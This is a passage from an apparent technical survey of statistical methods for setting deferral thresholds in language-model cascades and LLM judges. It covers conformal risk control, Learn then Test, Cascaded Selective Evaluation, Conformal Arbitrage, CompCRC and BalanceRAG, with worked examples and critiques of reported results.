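If the large model is wrong on 4% of queries and the operator calibrates excess errors at α = 2%, the total error rate is at most 6% on average. The operator usually doesn't know the 4% exactly, so it is better to promise an average error rate at most two percentage points higher than if the large model answered every query. Calibration requires the large model's answer to every calibration query, including those the cascade would not defer. When each query has only one right answer, the operator can calibrate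 without labels by counting every kept answer that differs from the large model's. Every excess error is such a disagreement, so the bound still holds, though the threshold may be higher than necessary.

Raising the threshold can increase or decrease the total error rate. Suppose the small model answers a query correctly with a score of 0.8 and the large model gets it wrong. The cascade is right at a threshold of 0.75 but wrong at 0.85, because it then passes the query to the large model. If the second model is a specialist, like the dog classifier described earlier, raising the threshold can turn many correct answers into wrong ones at once.

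Applying conformal risk control to such an error is unsafe. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case in which the true average loss is arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. Their repair replaces each query's loss at threshold t with its highest loss at t or any higher threshold. For the total error, the repaired loss is exactly the right-hand side of the inequality above. When the large model is wrong on a query, the strictest threshold defers that query and produces an error, so the repaired loss is 1 at every threshold short of shutting down. When the large model is right, the only possible error is an excess error, so the repaired loss equals the excess error.

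An operator who wants a total error rate of at most 5% can therefore add the large model's errors to the excess errors and allow at most 49 in 999 queries. If the large model alone makes 50 or more errors, no threshold passes. Deferring every query would then limit accepted errors but might not limit total errors to 5%, because the large model's own error rate may be higher than that. The operator can keep the guarantee only by returning no answers.

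*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a milder one that adjusts the average error curve instead of each query's loss. The milder version gives a lower curve but omits the finite-sample correction, and its guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit.

The selective error rate isn't monotone either. If one of 20 accepted answers is wrong and a higher threshold drops one of the right ones, the rate rises from 5% to 5.3%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that an expectation guarantee can survive if the threshold is stable, meaning that adding or removing a single example barely moves it. The guarantee then has an extra term, 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K]/(n + 1), where K is the largest number of places the threshold shifts along the sorted scores. With 999 calibration queries and α = 5%, each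 place adds 0.19 percentage points. The proof measures this excess as a share of all queries, so the term must be divided by coverage before it is added to the selective error rate, a step the published corollary omits.

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, claim a selective error rate of at most α on average, with no extra term added to α. Their rule requires the number of accepted calibration errors to be at most one less than α times the number of accepted answers. The measured rates in their experiments stayed below the target, but a simple case contradicts the theorem. Suppose the small model is wrong 10% of the time, the score is pure noise and α is 5%. With probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%, the 20 top-scoring calibration answers are all correct, and the rule then starts accepting answers. Those answers are still wrong 10% of the time. Any rule that ever accepts an answer in this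 case has the same problem. A high-probability guarantee can still hold, because it only requires the chance of wrongly starting to accept answers to stay below δ.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

The usual high-probability method is Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, built from classical hypothesis testing. For each candidate threshold, the operator tries to reject the hypothesis that the true error rate is above α. Suppose k calibration answers pass the threshold and e of them are wrong. If the true selective error rate were exactly α, the number of errors would follow a binomial distribution. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors:

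p = P(Bin(k, α) ≤ e).

The threshold passes if p ≤ δ. Equivalently, it passes if an upper bound on the error rate is no higher than the target. This bound is the highest error rate at which the probability of seeing e or fewer errors is at least δ. For example, 5 errors in 200 accepted answers is an observed rate of 2.5%, and with δ = 10% the upper bound is about 4.6%, so the threshold passes for a 5% target. With six errors, the bound would exceed 5% and the threshold would fail.

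Testing many thresholds creates a new problem, since each one has its own chance of passing by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With a thousand thresholds and α = 5%, it raises the minimum number of error-free accepted answers from 45 to 180. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division. The operator fixes an order before looking at the calibration labels, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The following invented example has α = 5% and δ = 10%:

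| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 0.016 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 0.062 | Pass |
| 0.85 | 260 | 8 | 3.1% | 0.094 | Pass |
| 0.80 | 320 | 13 | 4.1% | 0.268 | Fail, stop |

The operator deploys a threshold of 0.85. The observed error rate at 0.80 is still under 5%, but a cascade with a true error rate of 5% would produce an observed rate at least that low 27% of the time.

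Testing every threshold at the full δ is safe because the procedure can certify a bad threshold, meaning one whose true error rate is above α, only if it certifies the first bad threshold in the order. That happens with probability at most δ, so later tests can't push the chance of certifying any bad threshold above δ. The argument doesn't assume that the error rate falls as the threshold rises, as *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) states explicitly. The order affects only how far the procedure gets before stopping.

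A poor starting point can stop the scan immediately, because very high thresholds accept so few answers that they would fail the test even if every answer were correct. In an image-classification experiment with a 15% target, Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore ran Learn then Test only on thresholds with at least 25 accepted answers. They also describe a version that splits δ among several starting points, which helps when a local rise in the error rate would end a single scan early.

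Since the error rate doesn't have to be monotone, the same tests can certify the total error rate. Each threshold then defines a complete cascade, and all n calibration queries count as trials, whichever stage answers them. However, testing the thresholds from strict to loose may be a bad order. Pona and colleagues instead order them by their observed error on a separate set of labelled data, starting with the lowest. Choosing the order becomes a larger problem when several thresholds must be set at once.

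Learn then Test also allows queries on which the cascade beats the large model to offset those on which it does worse. The excess error counts only the queries on which the small model does worse. One could instead score each query +1 when the cascade is wrong and the large model right, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss of this kind to compare a language model that has read possibly misleading material with the same model without it. Earlier work set negative losses to zero. The paper instead rescales the loss and the target together to the range from 0 to 1, which keeps the gains and preserves the guarantee. Its system ran more than 50% faster than the earlier approach on every task in the paper.

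The rescaled loss takes three values, so the exact binomial test no longer applies. Wynn and colleagues use a general-purpose bound, which needs many labelled queries when the target is small. If the cascade and the large model do equally well on the calibration set, certifying that the cascade is at most two points worse takes roughly 8,000 labelled queries. A bound that uses the observed variance would need fewer, because the two systems are either both right or both wrong on most queries, which keeps the variance low.

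### How much data one threshold needs

Conformal risk control can accept answers only if 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, where n is the number of labelled queries. At α = 5%, this takes at least 19 labelled queries, with a threshold above the most confident wrong answer. At α = 1%, it takes at least 99.

The binomial test needs more. With no errors among k accepted answers, the p-value is (1 − α)ᵏ. At α = 5% and δ = 10%, this first falls to 0.1 or below at k = 45. The next table gives the minimum number of accepted answers for other targets and numbers of errors, all with δ = 10%:

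| Target α | No errors | 1 error | 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 38 | 91 |
| 5% | 45 | 77 | 184 |
| 2% | 114 | 194 | 462 |
| 1% | 230 | 388 | 926 |

These 45 labelled answers must all be ones the threshold accepts, so a threshold that accepts 30% of queries needs about 150 labelled queries. Halving the target error rate α roughly doubles the requirement. Cutting the failure probability δ tenfold, from 10% to 1%, only doubles it. At α = 5%, the minimum rises from 45 accepted answers to 90, provided none of them are wrong.

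More data doesn't help if the small model is too weak for the target. Suppose it would get a share μ of all queries wrong if it answered everything, with μ above α. To reach a selective error rate of α, the cascade must defer at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the queries. Kotte derives this by supposing that every deferred query is one the small model would have got wrong, which is the best that any score could do. For the largest of Kotte's models on a task of finding names in text, μ was 24%, so a 10% target requires deferring at least 15.6% of queries. On the trivia benchmark NQ Open the average model was wrong 80% of the time and would have to defer 78%. For the accepted-error rate, the same reasoning gives a minimum of μ − α. Computing μ on a few hundred labelled queries is a cheap check before any calibration.

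Real scores fall well short of this ideal. Kotte tried 716 configurations, made from six open-weight models, eight datasets and up to six scores. At targets below 20%, 51 configurations passed with a bound that uses only the observed average, 72 with one that also uses the variance, and 80 with a sequential betting test. Some may have failed because the scan began at thresholds with as few as 20 accepted answers. With 20 answers and no errors, the first bound is still 27%, which is above these targets, so a scan that starts there stops immediately.

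Chen and Li also tried to certify selective error rates. On Omni-MATH, 3 of 72 attempts succeeded, all three at a 30% target. On DAPO, an easier collection of mathematics problems, 49 of 72 succeeded. They calculate that certifying a 10% target with ten candidate thresholds requires 44 error-free accepted answers, twice the figure in the table, because they divide δ by ten.

### Conformal Arbitrage

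Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, built a two-stage system on conformal risk control. A cheap "primary" model answers first, and a more careful "guardian", which may be a larger model or a human expert, handles the queries it passes on. The system works on questions with a fixed list of possible answers:

1. The primary model gives every option a score.
2. The system makes a shortlist of all options whose scores are within λ of the highest.
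3. If the shortlist has one option, the system returns it.
4. Otherwise the guardian chooses from the shortlist.

The deferral score is the gap between the primary model's two best options, and λ is the threshold. A larger λ lengthens the shortlists and sends more questions to the guardian. The calibrated loss is 1 when the guardian's preferred answer is correct and the shortlist leaves it out. This loss never rises as λ grows, so conformal risk control applies. The loss is the excess error again, with the guardian as the large model, so controlling it at α keeps average accuracy at most α below that of always asking the guardian. This holds if the guardian still picks its preferred answer when it sees only the shortlist.

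Overman and Bayati ran their main experiment on 684 four-option questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. GPT-4.1-nano was the primary model and GPT-4.1 was the guardian. They averaged the results over 30 random splits into 400 calibration and 284 test questions. The last column compares the system with a router that costs the same but chooses between the two models at random.

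| Policy | Accuracy | Drop from guardian (points) | Sent to guardian | Cost per 1,000 questions | Gain over random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 55.9% | 27.4 | 0% | $0.03 | – |
| α = 25% | 62.1% | 21.2 | 28% | $0.19 | −1.1 |
| α = 20% | 67.2% | 16.1 | 34% | $0.23 | +1.9 |
| α = 10% | 76.6% | 6.7 | 62% | $0.41 | +3.1 |
| α = 5% | 80.6% | 2.7 | 79% | $0.52 | +1.6 |
| Guardian only | 83.3% | 0 | 100% | $0.62 | – |

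The guarantee held, with the average drop below α at every setting, usually by several points. Part of the slack probably comes from questions that the primary model got right and the guardian got wrong, which lower the average drop but not the loss. The gain over random routing was small, at most 3.1 points, so the primary model's score gap was only a weak guide to which questions to pass to the guardian.

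A stronger primary model helped more. GPT-4.1-mini was 77.4% accurate alone, and with α = 2.5% the combined system matched the guardian's accuracy at 61% of its cost. Letting the guardian see all four options instead of the shortlist also raised accuracy, from 76.6% to 78.5% at α = 10%, for about 3% more money. On MMLU, the system beat random routing by 1.8 points at α = 10% but did slightly worse at α = 5% and 25%.

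A second experiment tested the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. It used 3,552 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, each with two replies, where the more helpful reply was also the less safe one. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness as the primary model. The loss was the extra severity of the chosen reply on a scale from 0 to 3, and it averaged 0.68 without a guardian. With a budget of 0.30, the guardian decided 72% of cases and the average loss fell to 0.25.

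That guardian, which stood in for a human safety judge, was a rule that looked up the dataset's severity labels and picked the safer reply. Its choices were therefore free of the mistakes, fatigue and inconsistency that affect people, so the experiment gives no evidence about how the system would perform with real reviewers. The other limits are that all the tasks had short lists of options, the cascade had only two stages, and the researchers estimated the cost of the shortened prompts instead of measuring it.

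### Which procedure fits which promise

The choice of guarantee depends first on whether controlling the error rate on average is enough. An operator who calibrates only once usually needs a high-probability guarantee. For the accepted-error rate, this guarantee is only slightly stricter than one on the average when the calibration set is large. The operator treats all 999 calibration queries as trials and tests thresholds in order. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, a threshold passes with up to 40 accepted errors, compared with 49 under conformal risk control.

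With small calibration sets the difference is larger, and conformal risk control may be the only procedure that accepts anything. It also suits a service that recalibrates often. The minimum sizes below are for α = 5%, δ = 10% where it applies, and no observed errors:

| Promise | Procedure | Minimum calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted-error rate at most α, on average | Conformal risk control | 19 queries |
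| At most α worse than the large model, on average | Conformal risk control on excess errors | 19 queries, with answers from both models |
| Accepted-error rate at most α, with high probability | Binomial tests on all queries | 45 queries |
| Selective error rate at most α, with high probability | Binomial tests on accepted answers | 45 accepted answers |
| Total error rate at most α, with high probability | Binomial tests on the whole cascade | 45 queries, with answers from both stages |

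Conformal risk control needs only exchangeable data, while the binomial tests need independent draws from one source. Ten questions from the same customer about the same invoice are not independent, and counting them as ten separate trials makes the p-value too small. In that case the operator can keep one question per customer, although this makes the calibration set smaller.

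## Certifying the stages one at a time

A cascade with several model stages has several thresholds to set. The obvious plan is to apply the single-threshold procedures in order, calibrating the first stage and then calibrating the second on the queries the first passes on. A threshold that worked for the second stage on a benchmark cannot simply be reused, because the first stage changes which queries the second receives.

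### What reaches a later stage

In the 1,000-query example, the small model kept 600 queries and passed on 400. Suppose the operator also runs the large model on the 600 kept queries, to see how it would have done there:

| Queries | Large model's errors if it answered all of them | Answers above its threshold | Wrong answers above its threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 that the small model kept | 12 (2%) | 590 | 10 (1.7%) |
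| 400 that the small model passed on | 48 (12%) | 300 | 24 (8%) |
| All 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 890 | 34 (3.8%) |

The large model is 94% accurate on a benchmark of all 1,000 queries, but only 88% accurate on the queries it receives in the cascade. If an operator calibrated the model's threshold on all 1,000 queries, its selective error rate would be 3.8% on the benchmark, under a 5% target, but 8% in the cascade.

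The drop happens because models tend to find the same queries hard, and people often do too. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each of 600 pairs of chatbot answers. On average, 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs that the cascade judged, compared with 81.5% on pairs that it declined. A later stage that specialises in what the earlier stage cannot do may avoid the drop, but an operator has to check this on declined queries.

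### Cascaded Selective Evaluation

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung and colleagues calibrate each stage on what the earlier stages declined. They call the method Cascaded Selective Evaluation. Its stages are language models acting as judges, which choose the better of two texts, and an error is a disagreement with the majority of human annotators. With K judges, a target level α and a failure probability δ, calibration works as follows:

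1. Test the first judge's thresholds on the whole calibration set, from strictest to loosest, using exact binomial tests with failure probability δ/K. Keep the last threshold that passes before the first failure.
2. Remove every item that the first judge accepts at that threshold.
3. Test the second judge's thresholds on the remaining items, again with failure probability δ/K.
4. Continue in the same way to the last judge.

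A judge with no passing threshold accepts nothing, so all its items move on.

The proof has two steps. Let Rᵢ be the error rate among the answers that stage i accepts, and let wᵢ be the share of all accepted answers that come from stage i. The shares add up to 1, and the selective error rate of the whole cascade is

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_K R_K.

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so R can exceed α only if at least one Rᵢ does. Each stage's test limits the probability of this to at most δ/K. Summing over the K stages, the probability that it happens at any stage is at most δ. This holds however the stages' errors depend on one another, because the sum bound doesn't require independence.

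In the running example, two thirds of the accepted answers come from the small model and one third from the large one, so R = ⅔ × 3% + ⅓ × 8% = 4.7%, and the cascade as a whole meets a 5% target. Cascaded Selective Evaluation would still reject the large model's threshold, because it requires an error rate of at most 5% at every stage separately. The large model would have to accept fewer answers and send more queries to people, even though the small model's low error rate keeps the overall rate below 5%.

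Certifying stage by stage also sets the first threshold without regard to the second. The first judge accepts as much as its test allows. But as *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out, an early threshold changes both how many records reach later stages and which ones, so the cheapest combination may need a stricter first threshold.

### The price of splitting δ

Dividing δ among the stages makes every test harder to pass. The following table gives the minimum number of accepted calibration answers that each stage needs when α = 5% and δ = 10%:

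| Model stages | Failure probability per stage | No errors | 1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45 | 77 |
| 2 | 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 3 | 3.3% | 67 | 103 |
| 5 | 2% | 77 | 115 |

Going from one stage to three raises the minimum number of accepted answers needed to certify each stage, assuming none are wrong, by about half, from 45 to 67. Dividing the data among the stages usually adds more to the number of labelled queries needed. If the third stage accepts only 10% of all queries, getting 67 accepted answers there takes about 670 labelled queries, while a first stage that accepts 60% needs about 112.

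The proof holds for any division of δ among the stages, equal or not, as long as the operator fixes it before looking at the calibration labels. With 1% for the first stage, 2% for the second and 7% for the third, the stages need at least 90, 77 and 52 labelled examples respectively, assuming no errors among them. Giving the largest share to the last stage makes sense because labelled examples are scarcest there.

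### Results with the judges of 2023 and 2024

The method's coverage depends on how well confidence separates good verdicts from bad ones. Jung and colleagues use a confidence score called Simulated Annotators. They show the judge five examples of one annotator's preferences, ask for a verdict, and repeat this with examples from four other annotators. The score is the average probability of the winning verdict over the five prompts. When the data have only one label per item, they use five different sets of examples instead.

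When GPT-4-turbo judged chatbot answers from the AlpacaEval benchmark, this score had an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.642 for the model's own probability for its verdict. AUROC here is the chance that a verdict people agree with gets a higher confidence than one they reject. The same procedure with random labels in the examples reached 0.705, so most of the gain didn't come from imitating annotators. On TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts, random labels raised the AUROC only from 0.731 to 0.734, while real labels raised it to 0.755.

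Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, calibrated on 500 items with δ = 10%. On ChatArena, a set of real conversations with chatbots, they asked for at least 85% agreement with people and repeated the experiment over 1,000 random splits:

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
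| All three judges, confidence of at least 0.85 | 79.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4, threshold chosen on observed error without a test | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Certified cascade | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Of the certified cascade's verdicts, 23.7% came from Mistral-7B, 58.8% from GPT-3.5 and 17.5% from GPT-4. On TL;DR, with a target of 90% agreement, the shares were 28.3%, 28.2% and 43.5%. Coverage on TL;DR fell quickly as the target rose, from 96% at a 70% target to 78% at 80%, 56% at 90% and 29% at 95%. All three judges have long been superseded, and newer ones would give different coverage and different shares, but the method doesn't depend on which models are used.

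Using five prompts per judge also raises the cost. On ChatArena, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair when each judge used five prompts, and 0.66 times as much when each used one. Coverage with one prompt was only 2.3 points lower.

Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile with the procedure. On TL;DR, the three judges accepted on average about 16%, 16% and 24% of items, which is about 79, 79 and 121 of the 500 calibration items. With so few items, tests with α = 10% and a failure probability of 3.3% allow at most 2, 2 and 5 disagreements, or about 3% of all accepted items. Disagreement is normally somewhat higher on new data, since the procedure picks thresholds that look good on the calibration set, but it should usually stay well below the 10% limit. Yet the average disagreement on test data was 9.1%, and Jung and colleagues report that it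 never fell below 7.6% in 1,000 runs.

The comparison with untested thresholds has a similar problem. Any threshold that passes the test also has an observed error below the target, so the first judge in the certified cascade should accept no more than it does under the untested rule. Yet Mistral-7B covered 5.6% of TL;DR under the untested rule and about 16% in the certified cascade. The baselines may have used a different confidence score, or the experiments may have used a looser test than the one in the paper. Either way, the success rates of about 91% are weaker evidence for the method than they appear, and a strict implementation would probably have lower coverage.

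Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, that agreement with people did not always rise with Simulated Annotators' confidence, and they trained a small network to rank verdicts instead. Ranking by confidence becomes less reliable when a judge must pick the best of many texts. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the stricter one had lower agreement. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, this happened in 14% of pairs when there were five candidate summaries and 34% when there were twenty. A random ordering would give about 50%. To address this, they have the judge make a shortlist first, then choose from it only when confident.

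Both papers treat a rising agreement curve as an assumption behind the original guarantee. Fixed-sequence tests don't need it, so a curve that dips in places can reduce coverage but doesn't make the certificate false. The shortlist method needs the extra assumption that the shortlist misses the best text no more often when the judge is confident.

### Calibration data that helped choose the filter

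The proof of Cascaded Selective Evaluation has a gap. The test for the second judge assumes that the remaining calibration items are a random sample of the queries that the first judge declines. But those items were also used to choose the first threshold, which determined which items remained. A future query isn't used in that choice, so it isn't fully interchangeable with the remaining calibration items.

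Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, show with a small example that this can break a guarantee. They set thresholds using ranks instead of binomial tests, but the problem is the same. The example starts with 40 calibration numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The first stage should let through half of all future numbers, so its threshold is the 21st smallest calibration number, and the 21 numbers at or below it go on to the second stage. The second stage should let through the larger half of what it receives, so its threshold is the 11th largest of those 21, which is the 11th smallest of the original 40.

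A future number passes both stages if it falls between the 11th and 21st smallest of the 40 calibration numbers. These numbers create 41 gaps, each equally likely to contain the future number, and ten of those gaps lie in that range. The chance of passing both stages is therefore 10/41, or 24.4%, which is below the required 25%. The guarantee fails because the number that set the first threshold stayed in the data for the second stage. If the second stage uses only the 20 numbers strictly below the threshold, the chance becomes 11/41, or 26.8%, and the guarantee holds.

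The error in this example is small, and Yang and colleagues show that for such fixed scores it is on the order of one divided by the number of calibration cases. It can go in either direction. In a cascade of judges, the first scan stops where the first judge's errors have accumulated, so the items just below the threshold probably contain more of its errors than a fresh sample would. This makes the second judge's calibration data slightly too hard if that judge tends to fail on the same items, which makes the test conservative, and slightly too easy if it is right exactly where the first is wrong. Either effect is probably minor with fixed scores and a few hundred labelled items, but the published proof doesn't cover it.

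Reusing data does much more damage when the operator also refits a score on it. For instance, an operator might train the second stage's deferral score on the queries that the first stage declined, then set its threshold on those same queries. Yang and colleagues show that in the worst case every reused item is worthless for calibration. In that case, if there are no fresh items, their guarantee holds only for a threshold that lets everything through.

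*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) measured the harm from fitting a confidence correction and an acceptance threshold on the same 1,000 decisions, in a system that escalates doubtful ones. The accepted answers had an error rate of 9.2% on those decisions but 13.0% on fresh ones at the same coverage, and the system missed its error target. Without the correction, the error rate was 14.3% on the original decisions and 12.7% on the fresh ones, so the fresh decisions were no harder.

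The cleanest remedy is to use a separate set of labelled queries for each stage. The operator sets the first threshold on the first set and freezes it, then runs the second set through the first stage and calibrates the second stage on the queries that the first stage declines. Given the frozen threshold, those queries are a random sample of what the second stage will receive, so the binomial test is exact. The operator can also retrain the second stage's score on the first set.

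Separate calibration sets need more labels than a shared one. In the running example, the small model accepts 60% of all queries and the large model accepts 30%. With two stages, each stage needs at least 59 accepted answers. A shared set must therefore contain at least 197 queries to give the large model enough. Separate sets need at least 99 and 197 queries, or 296 in total. The difference grows with the number of stages. In a simulated inventory problem with ten stages and 300 calibration cases, Yang and colleagues found that in about two thirds of runs, at least one stage had too few cases to set a finite threshold.

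Operators who cannot afford separate sets have other options:

- They can allow for every first threshold that the scan might have chosen. With ten candidates for the first threshold and two stages, the second stage's failure probability drops from 5% to 0.5%, and its error-free minimum rises from 59 to 104 accepted answers.
- They can use fresh data only after refitting a score, and share one set among the stages in between. Yang and colleagues prove that this works for rank-based thresholds if the scores of all the stages sharing a set were fixed using earlier data only. That earlier data can include the sets that calibrated previous stages.
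- For rank-based thresholds with fixed scores, they can decide in advance how many calibration cases each stage will remove, as *COINS* (2026) does. All stages can then share one set.

### CompCRC and error budgets that add up

Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing all the thresholds before certification begins. Their method, Compositional Conformal Risk Control (CompCRC), limits the accepted-error rate, which is the sum of the stages' contributions. In the running example, the small model contributes 1.8 percentage points and the large model 2.4. With a limit of 5%, an operator could allow them 2.2 and 2.8 points respectively, and both would be within their limits. The large model's selective error rate of 8%, which ruled it out under Cascaded Selective Evaluation, is acceptable here because the model answers only 30% of the queries.

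The full procedure has four steps:

1. On a construction set, find thresholds for each of several ways of dividing α into stage budgets α₁, …, α_K. Discard any candidate that exceeds a stage budget, or that is less accurate or much more expensive than a simple routing baseline.
2. On a selection set, choose the candidate with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy, and freeze it.
3. For each stage k, run the whole frozen cascade on a certification set of n_k queries and count the wrong answers, m_k, that stage k accepts. The stage passes if (m_k + 1)/(n_k + 1) ≤ α_k.
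4. Deploy the cascade if every stage passes. Otherwise use a fallback system chosen in advance.

The budget rules combine three factors. Each factor can be on or off, so there are eight rules. The cost factor gives more of the budget to cheap models, the flow factor gives more to stages that few queries reach, and the error factor gives more to stages with a high error rate. With α = 45% and only the cost factor on, the three stages in the experiments received budgets of 26.3%, 13.2% and 5.5%.

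The pass test has the same form as the threshold rule in conformal risk control, but it gives a yes or no for a fixed cascade. Suppose a stage has n certification queries and one future query, and let S be the number of accepted errors at that stage among all n + 1 queries. Under exchangeability, each of these queries is equally likely to be the future one. Leaving out the future query removes at most one error, and the test adds one back, so the stage can pass only if S/(n + 1) ≤ α_k. The chance that the stage passes and the future query is one of its accepted errors is therefore at most α_k. The cascade runs only if every stage passes, so adding these bounds across stages shows that the chance that it runs and accepts an error on the future query is at most α.

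Because the thresholds are already frozen, every stage can be certified on the same queries. Sun and colleagues used separate sets of 318, 318 and 384 queries, but all three stages could have used all 1,020. The system-wide guarantee doesn't need stage budgets either, because the same test on the total number of accepted errors, with the total budget α, gives the same bound. Stage budgets show which stage is over its limit, but they can also reject a cascade that is within the total budget. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with α = 25%, the stage statistics added up to only 18%, but the cascade failed certification because the last model had 11 accepted errors in 384 queries and its budget allowed ten.

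The guarantee bounds the chance that a cascade passes certification and then accepts a wrong answer, counting every failed certification as zero errors. It does not bound the error rate of cascades that have passed. Suppose a one-stage cascade has a true accepted-error rate of 8%, the target is 5%, and the certification set has 199 queries. The cascade passes if it makes at most nine errors, which happens about 4% of the time. Averaged over all attempts, the accepted-error rate is 4% × 8%, or about 0.3%, well below the target. But whenever this cascade passes, its operator gets an error rate of 8%. To protect against that, an operator can replace the pass test with a binomial test at δ/K for each stage, which gives a high-probability guarantee on the accepted-error rate.

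### CompCRC's three-model experiment

Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of Llama-3.2-3B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-14B on MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short passage. They also tested Global-CRC, a baseline that certifies only the total. The table shows accuracy on 300 test questions per benchmark, with the average cost per question in brackets. One call to the 3B model costs 1.

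| System | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model alone | 74.7% (1.00) | 54.7% (1.00) | 41.7% (1.00) |
| 9B model alone | 85.0% (1.67) | 86.7% (1.67) | 69.3% (1.67) |
| 14B model alone | 88.3% (4.76) | 91.7% (4.76) | 75.0% (4.76) |
| Global-CRC, α = 45% | 82.0% (1.83) | 74.7% (1.78) | 63.0% (2.48) |
| CompCRC, α = 45% | 83.3% (1.95) | 75.3% (1.76) | 65.0% (1.73) |

The 9B model alone was more accurate and cheaper than CompCRC on all three benchmarks, and its error rate was far below the 45% target on each. On MMLU even the 3B model's error rate was only 25.3%, so an operator with this target would have no reason to build a cascade. Sun and colleagues report results for α = 45% because both certified methods passed at that target on every benchmark. The smallest targets at which CompCRC passed were 35% on MMLU, 30% on GSM8K and 40% on HellaSwag, all above the 9B model's error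 rate.

Most of the cascade's mistakes on GSM8K came from letting the weakest model, the 3B, answer too often. It made about four fifths of the accepted errors on the certification data. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) explains the general problem with an identity showing that when the last model answers every deferred query, the cascade can beat that model only on queries that an earlier model keeps. In one of the paper's cascades, Google's Gemini did better than a cheaper model on 16 deferred comparisons and worse on one, but Gemini alone would have given the same verdicts on those comparisons. On the comparisons that the cheaper model kept, the two models were mostly right or wrong together, so the cascade had little chance to beat Gemini.

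CompCRC's selection rule tends to have the same effect. It minimises cost divided by accuracy, and by that measure the 3B model alone was the best system in the table on all three benchmarks. Dividing the budget equally among the stages gave accuracy 1.3 to 3 points higher than the cost-based rule, at a higher cost.

CompCRC was more accurate than Global-CRC by 1.3 points on MMLU, 0.7 on GSM8K and 2.0 on HellaSwag, or four, two and six questions out of 300. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of two to three points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The 30% cost saving on HellaSwag is too large to dismiss as chance, though using the 9B model alone was still slightly cheaper.

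Answers that no stage accepted barely affected these results, since there were only three, all on GSM8K. All three were wrong, but none counted toward the accepted-error rate. The fallback after a failed certification could matter much more, because it answers every query and all its answers count as error-free under the guarantee.

The MMLU results also cast doubt on exchangeability. In the cascade that failed certification at α = 30%, the 3B model had 112 accepted errors among 318 certification questions, or 35%. Its error rate on all the certification questions must have been at least that high, yet it got only 25% of the test questions wrong. In the cascade that passed at α = 45%, the three stages' accepted errors totaled 40% on the certification data and 17% on the test data, a gap far too large to be chance. On GSM8K and HellaSwag, the corresponding figures differ by no more than about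 three points. The MMLU certification questions were apparently harder than the test questions, perhaps because the mix of subjects was different. Here the mismatch only made certification stricter than necessary, but if the harder questions had been in the test set, the cascade could have passed certification and then exceeded its error budget.

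## Certifying all thresholds together

With a 5% limit on the selective error rate, certifying stage by stage rejects the running example because the large model gets 8% of its answers wrong, even though the pooled error rate is 4.7%. Joint calibration treats each combination of thresholds as one cascade and tests only the pooled error rate, so the small model's lower error rate can offset the large model's higher one.

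The pooled test still needs a safety margin. If the 1,000 queries were the calibration set, 42 wrong answers in 900 would give a p-value of about 0.36 at α = 5%. With δ = 10%, the cascade passes only with 36 or fewer wrong answers in 900, so joint calibration would reject these thresholds too. Suppose the operator makes the large model's threshold stricter, so that it answers 250 queries and gets 15 wrong. The cascade then passes with 33 wrong answers in 850, even though the large model's own error rate is 6%. The large model would have failed a separate test using half of δ, where the limit is 6 wrong answers in 250.

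### BalanceRAG and its grid of threshold pairs

Jia and colleagues' BalanceRAG sets two thresholds together. A language model first answers unaided and then, if necessary, answers again with four retrieved documents. The default score measures uncertainty. The model writes 20 sample answers, and the score is high when the answers differ in meaning. A loose threshold therefore accepts some answers that a strict one would reject as too uncertain.

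Calibration works as follows:

1. Choose a list of thresholds for each stage. Every pair, one threshold from each list, is a point on a grid.
2. Run both stages on every calibration question, including those the first stage would have kept.
3. Use 40% of the calibration questions to choose a starting pair, and the other 60% for all the tests.
4. For each pair, count the accepted answers M and the wrong ones among them K. The p-value is P(Bin(M, α) ≤ K), as for a single threshold.
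5. Give the starting pair the whole failure probability δ as its budget. Certify any pair whose p-value is no higher than its budget.
6. When a pair passes, hand its budget to the neighbouring pairs that are one step looser in either threshold. Repeat until no further pair passes.
7. Deploy the certified pair that accepts the most calibration answers.

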